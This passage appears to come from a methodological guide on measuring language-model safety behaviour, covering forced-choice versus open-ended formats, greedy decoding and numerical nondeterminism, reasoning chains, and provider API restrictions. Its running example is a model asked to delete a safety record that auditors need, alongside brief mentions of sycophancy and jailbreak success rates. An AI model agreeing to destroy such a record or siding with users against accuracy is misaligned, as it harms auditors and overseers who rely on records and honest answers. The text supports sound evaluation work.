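Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts and opinion pieces on the same statements. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in its own writing. Some inconsistency was expected, because rewording the multiple-choice question also produced contradictory answers on 23 statements for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral. Random inconsistency would have produced changes in both directions, but no statement went from disagreement to agreement. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so these answers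 were still partly constrained. The researchers recommend limiting claims to the setting of the test.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show similar effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same items with and without answer options. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% without the options. On 70 sycophancy items, the share of answers that did not simply side with the user rose by 19.6 points, and the models changed places:

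| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 ranks first when the options are listed and Opus 4.6 ranks first when they aren't, so no single correction would turn one column into the other. Part of the difference may come from the marking, because Gringras extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers but used a language model to judge the open-ended ones.

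The evidence on how much the format matters is mixed. A review by Didenko and colleagues reports that Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions about values. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural alignment effects became stronger without fixed options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers became nearly random after they corrected for order and label bias, which suggests the models had little underlying preference for those biases to distort. The review also cites a comparison of a values questionnaire with free-text responses to situations, in which the median rank correlation within a model was only 0.04.

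These results may be less contradictory than they look. A model's answer probably stays the same across formats when its preference is strong, and changes more easily when its preference is weak. Röttger and colleagues found that unstable answers were concentrated on some of the 62 statements, which fits this explanation. But the studies also asked about different subjects and used different models, and nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly. An evaluator can't assume that new items will give results like Moore's or Röttger's, and has to test a sample in both formats.

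### What forced choice is good for

Forced choice needs no judge model because a program can mark the answers. This matters because the choice of judge can affect the conclusions. Gringras calculated that a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

Reading label probabilities also avoids the unparseable answers that can occur when the evaluator collects written ones. In *GYROval*, 1.8% of the English responses were neither A nor B. Few were explicit refusals, but for three models they included every response to 11 of the scenarios. Label probabilities would have produced a number in each of these cases, so evaluators still have to treat a low probability on the options as a warning.

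Fixed answers make items comparable and reduce the computation needed to run many of them. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) collected millions of responses to the Political Compass Test under different personas and prompts, a scale at which open-ended answers would have taken too much computation. It presents the results only as positions on that test, not as evidence of how models reason about politics in general.

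Forced choice is best suited to claims about a change within one format. If training lowers the probability of "Delete the record" from 0.55 to 0.30, averaged over both orders of the two listed answers, the model's choice between them has changed. Forced choice can also show that a detail in the prompt matters, if changing that detail has a larger effect than an irrelevant edit.

Comparisons between models are weaker evidence, and the absolute level is weaker still. In *GYROval*, the order of the 20 models was more stable than chance across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, but some models in the middle of the ranking moved by 9 to 14 places between roles. On average, models chose the counted values 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. A statement such as "the model chooses to keep the record 70% of the time" therefore has to name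 the options and the role. It doesn't show how often the model would refuse in its own words or what it would do as an agent.

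## Decoding at temperature zero

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It works for answers of any length, and the evaluator doesn't need access to the token probabilities. Many published benchmark scores come from a single greedy run. Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but the score then describes the model at a temperature that many products don't use, and it can still change from one run to the next.

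### What a greedy answer represents

When the answer is one token, greedy decoding returns the model's most likely answer. It may miss the most likely longer answer, because it picks the most likely token at each step without considering what can follow. Suppose a reply can start with token A, which has a probability of 0.6, or token B, which has 0.4. The most likely continuation after A has a probability of 0.3, and the most likely one after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a reply with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The best reply starting with B is twice as probable, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

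The greedy reply can also differ from what the model does most often. Suppose a model asked to delete the safety record starts its reply with "I" 60% of the time and with "Sure" 40% of the time. After "I" it refuses 55% of the time and agrees 45% of the time, and after "Sure" it always agrees. Greedy decoding picks "I" and then produces a refusal, but the same model sampled at T = 1 agrees 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 = 67% of the time.

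A long greedy reply is also very unlikely to be sampled word for word. If each of its 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model would write it about once in 38,000 samples. Many of the other replies may say much the same thing, but the greedy reply alone doesn't show whether they do.

### What rounding does to the score

On a one-token item with two possible answers, greedy decoding rounds the expected score to 0 or 1. Miller uses two cases to show how this affects a test.

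When expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding has the same effect as top-choice accuracy. The average stays at 0.50, but the variance between items triples, which cancels the gain from removing sampling noise.

In Miller's other case, the items' expected scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Three quarters of them lie above 0.5, so the greedy score is 0.75, while the true average is 0.67. Greedy decoding also raises the variance between items about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The table applies both cases to a test of 200 items.

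| Expected scores | Readout | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Token probabilities | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| Between 0 and 1 | One sample | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Greedy decoding | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| Between 1/3 and 1 | Token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.014 |
| Between 1/3 and 1 | One sample | 0.67 | 0.033 |
| Between 1/3 and 1 | Greedy decoding | 0.75 | 0.031 |

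In the last row, the standard error is slightly smaller than with one sample, but the 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 0.81 and excludes the true average. Adding items makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

Rounding exaggerates whichever answer the model usually favours, so greedy decoding tends to understate the problem on a safety test where the unwanted answer is usually the less likely one. If the probability of the unwanted answer is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the model gives that answer in 20% of samples but never under greedy decoding. Much rarer behaviour disappears in the same way.

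### Why a greedy answer can change

A greedy answer can change because the order in which the hardware adds numbers affects the rounding, and therefore the logits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. The smallest BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

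In September 2025, Horace He published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. He argues that the order of additions changes mainly because server load varies, which changes the batch size. This also happens on other kinds of processor. Many people had blamed the random order in which parallel operations finish, but according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a typical pass through a model usually contains no operations for which that order matters. In the article's own test, temperature-zero requests produced 80 different outputs, and software that computes the same result whatever the batch size reduced these to one.

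Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same pattern. They ran fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, one at a time and recorded the most likely next token at each of 32,640 positions. A second run, also one at a time, gave identical results. They then ran the texts in batches of 32:

| Number format | Typical change in the gap between the top two logits | Positions where the top token changed |
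|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, with three more binary digits of precision than BF16. Each extra digit halves the rounding step, so the step in FP16 should be one eighth as large, which matches the measurement.

Changes this small can reverse the order of two tokens only when their probabilities are nearly equal. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the two leading candidates were "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% under one set-up, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% under another. The two runs produced different words at that point, so every later token depended on a different text.

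This is more likely to happen in longer answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a related model on school mathematics problems. Its answers averaged 119 tokens, and batching changed the top token at about 0.65% of positions. If the changes were independent, 54% of answers would contain at least one, and 53.8% did. At that rate, an answer of several thousand tokens would almost certainly diverge somewhere.

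### How much text and scores move

Yuan and colleagues tested how this affects benchmark results. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The two DeepSeek models, which write long reasoning before they answer, had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the other two had a limit of 2,048. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on the AIME'24 competition problems and on MATH500.

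| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is nearly three problems. If 30 items were evenly spread in difficulty and the evaluator sampled each once, the score would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points between runs. For the model in the top row, greedy decoding was therefore about as unstable as sampling might have been. The length of its answer to the same problem also varied across the 12 set-ups, with a standard deviation that averaged about 9,200 tokens.

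The effect may be larger on the reasoning models because their answers are longer or because near-ties are more frequent. Yuan and colleagues observed that the gap in probability between these models' top two tokens was often tiny. FP16 was usually more stable than BF16, but with the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was 6.00 points in FP16 and 4.60 in BF16.

Changing the software has a similar effect. Verma compared FlashAttention and FlashInfer, two packages that use different implementations of the same formula for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. With greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B gave different text under the two packages on 55.1% of 256 school mathematics problems. To check for ordinary variation between runs, he repeated runs with the same package, and only 0.86% of the texts differed. With a shorter limit on answer length,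 the text differed between packages on 39.1% of problems for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.0% for Mistral-7B.

Different text often leads to the same final answer. In the Qwen test, accuracy was 90.2% with one package and 92.6% with the other. This difference of six questions is too small to show that either package is better. Verma examined how answers are affected by prefix caching, which saves time by reusing stored calculations when prompts share an opening. On five sets of 200 problems, switching it on changed 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's texts, but average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. About 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong and about 1.4% from wrong to right.

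A safety test could show the same stable average while individual items changed, so anyone who reports that a model refused a particular request under greedy decoding should check whether it still refuses under a different set-up. Larger shifts in the average are also possible. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues that ran identical model weights on different inference engines, the programs that execute a model. Accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five engines for one reasoning model, and the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, varied by 8.9 points. Some of this variation came from rounding and some from different default settings, which an evaluator can correct.

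### How far this affects token probabilities

Measurements based on token probabilities use the same logits, so rounding errors affect them too. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They asked four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters to answer ten questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and explain their answers. They ran each question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, in batches of 2 to 16, on four types of chip. They then compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position, stopping where the runs first produced different tokens.

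For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities in the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1% of them, the difference reached 5 percentage points. The small overall figure is partly misleading, because most of the tokens had probabilities close to 0 or 1, which barely changed between runs. Most of the variation was in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and it was similar for all the models and chips.

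The softmax formula explains this. The logits varied by about the same amount everywhere, but a small shift δ in the margin between two answers changes the probability p of one of them by roughly

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × δ

This is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the example with "know" and "have", the margin moved by about 0.125. The same shift would raise the "Yes" probability on the record-deletion item from 0.30 to about 0.33, but would raise a probability of 0.010 only to 0.011.

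So a probability of 0.30 is less exact than it looks, but the error matters little in an average over many items. If each of 200 evenly spread probabilities moved independently by 0.03, the test score would typically move by 0.002, a tenth of the standard error from question noise. The same shift has a much more abrupt effect under greedy decoding. About 12 of the 200 items have probabilities close enough to 0.5 for a logit shift of 0.125 to reverse the answer, and each reversal changes the item's score by a whole point.

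The error matters more when an evaluator compares two prompts that differ in one detail. A difference of 0.1 between their logit margins could come entirely from running the prompts in different batches. The evaluator can run each prompt in several different batches to see how much its margin changes, or run the whole comparison in FP32. A baseline measured by making irrelevant edits to the prompt will also include this error if the edited prompts are run under the same conditions.

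Researchers disagree about whether larger batches cause larger errors. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size on every model and chip. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no change between batches of 2 and 64, but they tested only one small model and compared each text alone with the same text in a batch. An evaluator can't rely on a small batch to prevent these errors.

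### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to use the same set-up for every run being compared. The evaluator records and keeps fixed the versions of the model, engine and attention package, the number format, the type and number of chips, the batch settings and whether prefix caching is on. In Verma's test, fewer than 1% of texts still differed when this was done. The evaluator must control the hardware, and a laboratory with other chips may still get different answers.

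A check that uses only one text length can also make a set-up look fully repeatable when it is not. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, running 256-token texts in a batch of 32 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 55% of positions. With 512-token texts, the gap did not change at any position, apparently because the software happened to use the same order of additions at that size.

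Computing in FP32 removes nearly all of the variation without requiring identical hardware. A small amount remained on MATH500, so even FP32 can't guarantee identical answers. FP32 also takes about twice the memory and computation of a 16-bit format. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. They recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

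Batch-invariant computation adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so it can give identical answers on a fixed set-up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used engine, added this as an option, based on code from Thinking Machines. This method is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which 11 requests ran together and only one needed a repeatable answer. The number of tokens generated per second fell by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower method.

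Newer methods reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* generates text the fast way and checks the tokens against a repeatable calculation. MarginGate, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe it, checks only positions where the top two tokens have similar scores, which were 18.56% of the total for Llama-3.1-8B. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size and shape of each calculation so that the ordinary fast software always adds numbers in the same order. On three large models, it processed text 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant computation. It works best when many requests all need repeatable answers, as is usual in an evaluation.

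Someone testing a hosted model whose provider doesn't offer these options has to rely on repeated runs. If the budget allows, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average accuracy, the average length and error bars. An evaluator who needs greedy answers can instead repeat the greedy run, ideally at different times of day so that the server load varies, and report the spread. This spread measures only the numerical variation. On the record-deletion item, a hundred greedy runs would all give "No", and their average would be no closer to 0.30 than a single run.

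Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model itself so that near-ties would be less common. They added a penalty to the usual training objective, L:

new objective = L + λ × max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and m is the smallest gap between z₁ and z₂ that incurs no penalty. The value of m is twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured amounts by which batching changed this gap.

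On school mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the share of answers that changed with the batch from 53.8% under ordinary training on the same problems to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes occurred at gaps about as large as before, and the benefit didn't carry over to programming problems. All the trained models had 0.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the effect on larger ones is unknown.

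This retraining could suit a developer who needs a more repeatable product and can accept some loss of accuracy. It is unsuitable for measuring an existing model, because the evaluator would be testing a different one. Widening the gap between the top two tokens changes their probabilities, so the retrained model would also behave differently when sampled.

### The argument against testing a single path

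Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that much of the variation the remedies above try to remove is information about the model. A language model represents a distribution over replies, and in their view, an evaluation that reduces it to one reply per prompt hides both abilities and failures. They prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, where repeated tests produce the same frequencies of outcomes even though individual replies differ.

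They tested this with 17 models on four language tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark whose tasks include judging a sentence's sentiment and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They rewrote the items in three ways that should not have changed the right answer: paraphrases, small changes in wording, and rewrites intended to confuse. For each item they took one greedy answer, then drew ten samples at temperature 0.7 and used the most common answer. They measured robustness as the average accuracy on the three rewritten sets divided by the accuracy on the original items.

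Robustness was generally higher with the ten samples than with greedy decoding. For the model that Joshi and colleagues list as "Claude", the ratio on the four tasks was between 0.85 and 0.91 with the ten samples and between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding. They conclude that greedy evaluation underestimates how well models generalise.

The experiment doesn't support this conclusion well because it compares one answer with a vote among ten, and voting can improve accuracy on its own. A vote also discards the distribution, as greedy decoding does. On the record-deletion item, the probability of "Yes" at a temperature of 0.7 is about 0.23, and "No" would win a vote among ten samples about 94% of the time, which is the same result as if the model never said "Yes".

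If the answer is a single token, the vote converges on the greedy answer as the number of samples grows, because lowering the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely. The two methods should then score about the same, so the large gaps probably come from something else, such as text that the models wrote before the label. The ratio of accuracy on the rewritten items to accuracy on the originals can also mislead. A model with 90% accuracy on the originals and 72% on the rewritten items has a ratio of 0.80. If sampling lowers accuracy on the originals to 80% and doesn't change accuracy on the rewritten items, the ratio rises to 0.90, even though the model hasn't improved on either set.

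The experiment also gives no reason to avoid repeatable computation. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from rounding errors early in their paper, but then treat greedy decoding as the kind of determinism that batch-invariant software is meant to provide. An evaluator can use such software and still sample. With fixed random seeds, the ten samples for each item will be the same on every run and still estimate how often the model gives each answer. Variation caused by server load is not useful for measuring the model's uncertainty.

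Their broader point about single-path evaluation is still right, and Miller's examples support it even without their data. Joshi and colleagues also accept that repeatable output is essential for debugging and for regression tests, which check whether a change to a system has broken something that used to work.

### When to use greedy decoding

Greedy decoding is the right method when the product itself uses it. If a company runs a classifier or data-extraction tool at temperature zero, a score from sampled outputs would describe a different setup from the one in use. The evaluation should use the product's inference engine, number format and typical load, because these affect rounding, which can change the output that users see.

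A product that decodes at temperature zero can still misbehave at a rate between 0 and 1, because its users phrase their requests differently. If "Yes" has a probability above 0.5 in 10% of the wordings that users try, the product will say "Yes" to about 10% of them, and to the same ones each time. Testing a single wording gives a measured rate of either 0 or 1. The evaluator therefore needs a sample of realistic wordings, and the error bar has to include question noise even though the answer to each wording doesn't vary.

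Greedy decoding is also good for regression tests. A developer who has moved a model to new software can compare the greedy replies before and after and find the first token that differs. The gap between the top two logits at that position helps to identify the cause. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's mathematics test, before they added the penalty, 95% of the changes due to batching occurred at gaps of 0.25 or less, and none at a gap above 0.5. A change at a much larger gap would suggest a real fault, such as a wrong chat template. These limits apply to one small model in BF16, so a developer would need to measure them on their own system by running the same prompts alone and in batches.

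Identical greedy replies show that the most likely token at each step stayed the same on those prompts after the move to new software. They can't show that a round of training left the model's behaviour unchanged, so the developer should use token probabilities or repeated samples for that comparison.

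## Models that reason first and interfaces that hide probabilities

In the examples so far, the model answered the record-deletion item without reasoning first. Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the probability of "Yes" then depends on that text. Outsiders also can't see token probabilities or set the temperature for several of the newest models, so an evaluator may have only samples to work with.

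### The answer probability is an average over chains

Suppose that the model now reasons before it answers. In half of its chains, it concludes that the manager has the authority to delete old records, and "Yes" then has a probability of 0.9. In the other half, it concludes that the auditors need the record, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of "Yes" is the average over all the chains c that the model could write, weighted by how likely each one is:

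P(Yes | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(Yes | prompt, c)

In this example, the item's expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. An evaluator who lets the model write one chain and then reads the probability of "Yes" gets either 0.9 or 0.1. Either number is exact for its chain but 0.4 away from the expected score. Greedy decoding has the same weakness because it follows a single chain. Reading the first token of the reply doesn't help either, because at that point the model is choosing the first word of its reasoning.

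No one can compute the sum exactly, because the number of possible chains is far too large. The evaluator can estimate it by sampling several chains, reading the probability of "Yes" after each one and averaging the readings. This removes only part of the sampling noise. If p is the probability of "Yes" after a chain, the variance of one sampled answer has two parts:

variance of a sampled answer = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

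In the example, a single sampled answer has a variance of 0.25. The choice of chain contributes 0.16, and the final draw between "Yes" and "No" contributes 0.09. Reading the probability instead of sampling the answer removes the 0.09, but only more chains can reduce the 0.16. With M chains, the variance of the average is 0.16/M, compared with 0.25/M for M sampled answers.

The saving depends on how settled the answer is when the reasoning ends:

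| "Yes" after each half of the chains | Variance of one sampled answer | Variance of one reading | Readings as precise as 100 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 64 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 96 |

A model that states its decision at the end of its reasoning and then repeats it as the answer belongs in the last row, where the readings save almost nothing. This pattern is probably common. An evaluator can check for it by running a pilot of about 20 chains per item and comparing the average of p(1 − p) with the variance of the readings.

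Some set-ups hide the probabilities but let the evaluator restart the model from a saved chain. Drawing five answers after each chain gives a variance of (0.16 + 0.09/5)/M, or 0.178/M, which is close to the variance from reading the probabilities directly. The extra answers add little compute because each is only a token or two, while a chain can run to thousands.

### Errors in reading after a chain

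The answer comes at a different position in every reply, so the evaluator has to find it each time. A program written for models that answer immediately can fail completely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests with ten models. One test stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6, an open model, produced a line break inside its reasoning, so the software recorded empty answers. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

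The audit also compared scores based on log-probabilities with scores based on generated answers. The two scores differed for eight of the ten models, by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. As in Verma's tests, the size of the gap depended on the model.

Discarding chains that hit the length limit before reaching an answer can bias the measured rate. Suppose 40% of chains are long and lead to deletion 80% of the time, while the rest are short and lead to deletion 30% of the time. The true deletion rate is 50%. If the limit cuts off half of the long chains and the evaluator discards them, the measured rate falls to 42.5%. The evaluator should raise the limit until few replies are incomplete, and report the share that remain incomplete.

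### Switching reasoning off or supplying a chain

An evaluator can avoid the noise from sampled reasoning chains by switching reasoning off or by giving the model a chain written in advance. Either way, a single measurement gives the exact probability of an answer, but it supports a claim only about the model without reasoning or with that particular chain, rather than about the model when it generates its own reasoning.

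With reasoning off, the model might say "Yes" with a probability of 0.30, as in the earlier examples, even though the average with reasoning on is 0.50. Neither number can be calculated from the other. The 0.30 is correct for a product that runs without reasoning, but it is weak evidence about one that runs with it. Switching reasoning off can also cause faults. Anthropic warns that with reasoning disabled, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes tool calls as plain text or leaves internal tags in its visible output. In a test of an agent, such a fault could look like a decision not to act.

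Supplying a chain of reasoning shows what the model concludes from it. This can be useful for testing whether a model follows an argument to its conclusion, but the model might rarely or never write that chain itself.

Supplying a chain of reasoning can also hide the effect of a detail in the prompt. Suppose that changing the audit from internal to external cuts the share of chains that favour the manager from 50% to 25%, and the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The detail works by changing the reasoning, so an evaluator who supplies the same chain with both prompts might read 0.9 each time and wrongly conclude that the detail has no effect.

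The evaluator has to sample reasoning chains separately for each prompt to find this effect, which adds sampling noise to the comparison. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.50 to 0.30, the evaluator needs about 55 chains per prompt if they can read the probability after each one, and about 90 if they can see only the answers.

### Temperature settings for reasoning models

Lowering the temperature would make the chains more alike, but it can also make a reasoning model work badly. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. If a model loops at temperature zero, its greedy score partly measures a fault that users rarely see at the default setting.

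This is a developer's advice about its own models, and the developer gives no measurement of the effect's size. Anyone who decodes a reasoning model greedily can check for the problem by also running the model at its default temperature and comparing the length of the replies and the share that never finish.

The evaluator should generate the reasoning chains with the product's settings and apply the same settings when reading the probability of the final answer. LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, runs Google's open model Gemma 4 by default with reasoning on, a temperature of 1 and a top-p cut-off of 0.95. If "Yes" has a probability of only 0.04 after some chain, this cut-off removes it, so that chain should count as 0 in the average, not 0.04.

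### What the providers allow

In 2026, the main commercial providers removed many of the controls that these methods need. The table shows what they allowed in autumn 2026, according to their documentation. Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons.

| Model | Temperature | Log-probabilities | Can the user switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed | None documented | Yes, at high effort or below |
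| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Fixed | None documented | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Fixed | None documented | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Fixed | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Adjustable with reasoning off | With reasoning off | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Fixed | No | No |
| Gemma 4, run locally | Adjustable | Yes | Yes |

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7 (released on 16 April 2026, according to Kim's *Claude Opus 4.7*), Anthropic returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Top-k limits how many of the most likely tokens stay available. Anthropic also says that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists the same restriction, and Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 to leave these settings out.

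Google made a similar change in July 2026 with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Its interface ignores the three settings on these models and will return an error if they are used with future ones. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the settings and lists "low" as the lowest reasoning level a user can choose.

An ignored setting is worse for an evaluator than an error, because the test appears to work. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, also drops the temperature setting for Opus 4.7 without an error. A script that sets the temperature to zero would collect ordinary samples and report them as greedy answers. The evaluator can check for this by asking for something open-ended, such as the name of any animal, 20 times at temperature zero and 20 times at the default. If the answers vary about as much at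 both settings, the temperature setting probably has no effect.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove custom temperature and log-probability settings whenever they use a GPT-6 model with reasoning on. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither setting and can't run with reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, can run without reasoning. Outsiders can therefore read token probabilities from some GPT-6 models, but only for behaviour without reasoning.

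Even an interface that offers log-probabilities may not return them reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the sampled token, but three gave a server error when the user asked for the two most likely tokens. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 could return the 20 most likely tokens.

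If an interface returns only the probability of the sampled token, an evaluator can still measure the probabilities of one-word answers that each have a single spelling. The evaluator repeats the request until both "Yes" and "No" have appeared and records the probability of each. This takes about four requests on average if "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.70, but about 100 if "Yes" has a probability of 0.01.

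The evidence on log-probabilities for Google's models comes from the company's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug. The reply was that the interface was working as intended and no longer returned them for Gemini 3 models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that requests for log-probabilities had worked until that day and then failed. An evaluator could therefore lose access to them halfway through a study.

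Providers are also withdrawing prefilling. Anthropic rejects it on Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, though Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still accept it. Anthropic removed it from the Opus line with Opus 4.6, one version before removing the temperature setting. Google rejects it starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Outsiders can't supply the reasoning either. Anthropic omits the reasoning text from Opus 5's replies by default, offers summaries on request and rejects conversations with edited reasoning. Sonnet 5.5 can also decline to reproduce its reasoning in the answer.

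An evaluator who runs an open-weight model directly doesn't face these limits and can set the temperature, read the logits at every position and restart from any chain of thought. But results from an open model don't show how a closed one behaves.

### Working from samples alone

Sampling at the default settings is less precise than using exact probabilities, but it still measures what people who use the same interface get. The loss of precision can be small for the average over a large test. With 200 evenly spread items, ten samples per item were nearly as precise as exact probabilities. The loss is much greater for a single item, where measuring a probability of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,100 samples.

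Forced choice is still possible without prefilling. Anthropic recommends using either structured outputs, which make the reply fit a set format, or a tool with a field that lists the permitted answers. Developers can no longer force Sonnet 5.5 to use the tool, so the model can still refuse or reply in ordinary text. Evaluators should count such replies as a separate outcome.

Evaluators need to set the effort level as carefully as they once set the temperature. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5, so "medium" doesn't produce the same amount of reasoning as it did on Sonnet 5. Part of any difference between the two models at "medium" may therefore come from the amount of reasoning. Running both models at two or three levels would show how much this matters.

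Safety filters can also affect which answers an evaluator collects. Anthropic runs classifiers that can decline a request to Sonnet 5.5, and developers can choose to send some declined requests to Sonnet 5 instead. An evaluator who leaves that option on may record Sonnet 5's answers as Sonnet 5.5's. With the option off, a declined request shows what users of the service experience, but not what the model would have answered.

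Google suggests making outputs more repeatable by writing explicit rules into the system instruction, which is text that accompanies every prompt. This suits someone building a product, but an evaluator who does it changes the prompt and so tests the model under different instructions. Asking the model to estimate its own probability of saying "Yes" isn't a good substitute for measuring that probability either, because, as Hu and Levy found, such estimates can disagree with the measured probabilities.

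### What to ask a developer for

A developer can read the probabilities that its public interface hides. Outside evaluators would benefit most from asking the developer to run the items internally and return three results for each chain: the probability of each listed answer, the total probability on the options and whether the chain reached an answer. For 200 items with 20 chains each, the developer would return 4,000 short records. These records leave out the raw reasoning and full probabilities, which developers may fear competitors could use to copy a model.

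The evaluator also needs to know the exact model version, effort level, temperature and any cut-offs, and whether safety filters were active. For behaviour that depends on the reasoning, it would help if the evaluator could restart the model from a saved chain, even without being able to read it. The developer should agree to keep the readout available until the study ends.

The evaluator can check the developer's numbers by drawing 20 samples per item through the public interface, with matching settings, to get an independent estimate of the same average. With 4,000 samples and 4,000 readings, the evaluator could usually detect a gap of about three percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that the developer had tested a different version, used different settings or read the wrong position.

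## Behaviours too rare to appear in a few samples

Suppose that a round of training lowers the probability of "Yes" on the record-deletion item to 0.001. Greedy decoding never produces it, because "No" is more likely. If every use of the model is independent and shows the behaviour with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

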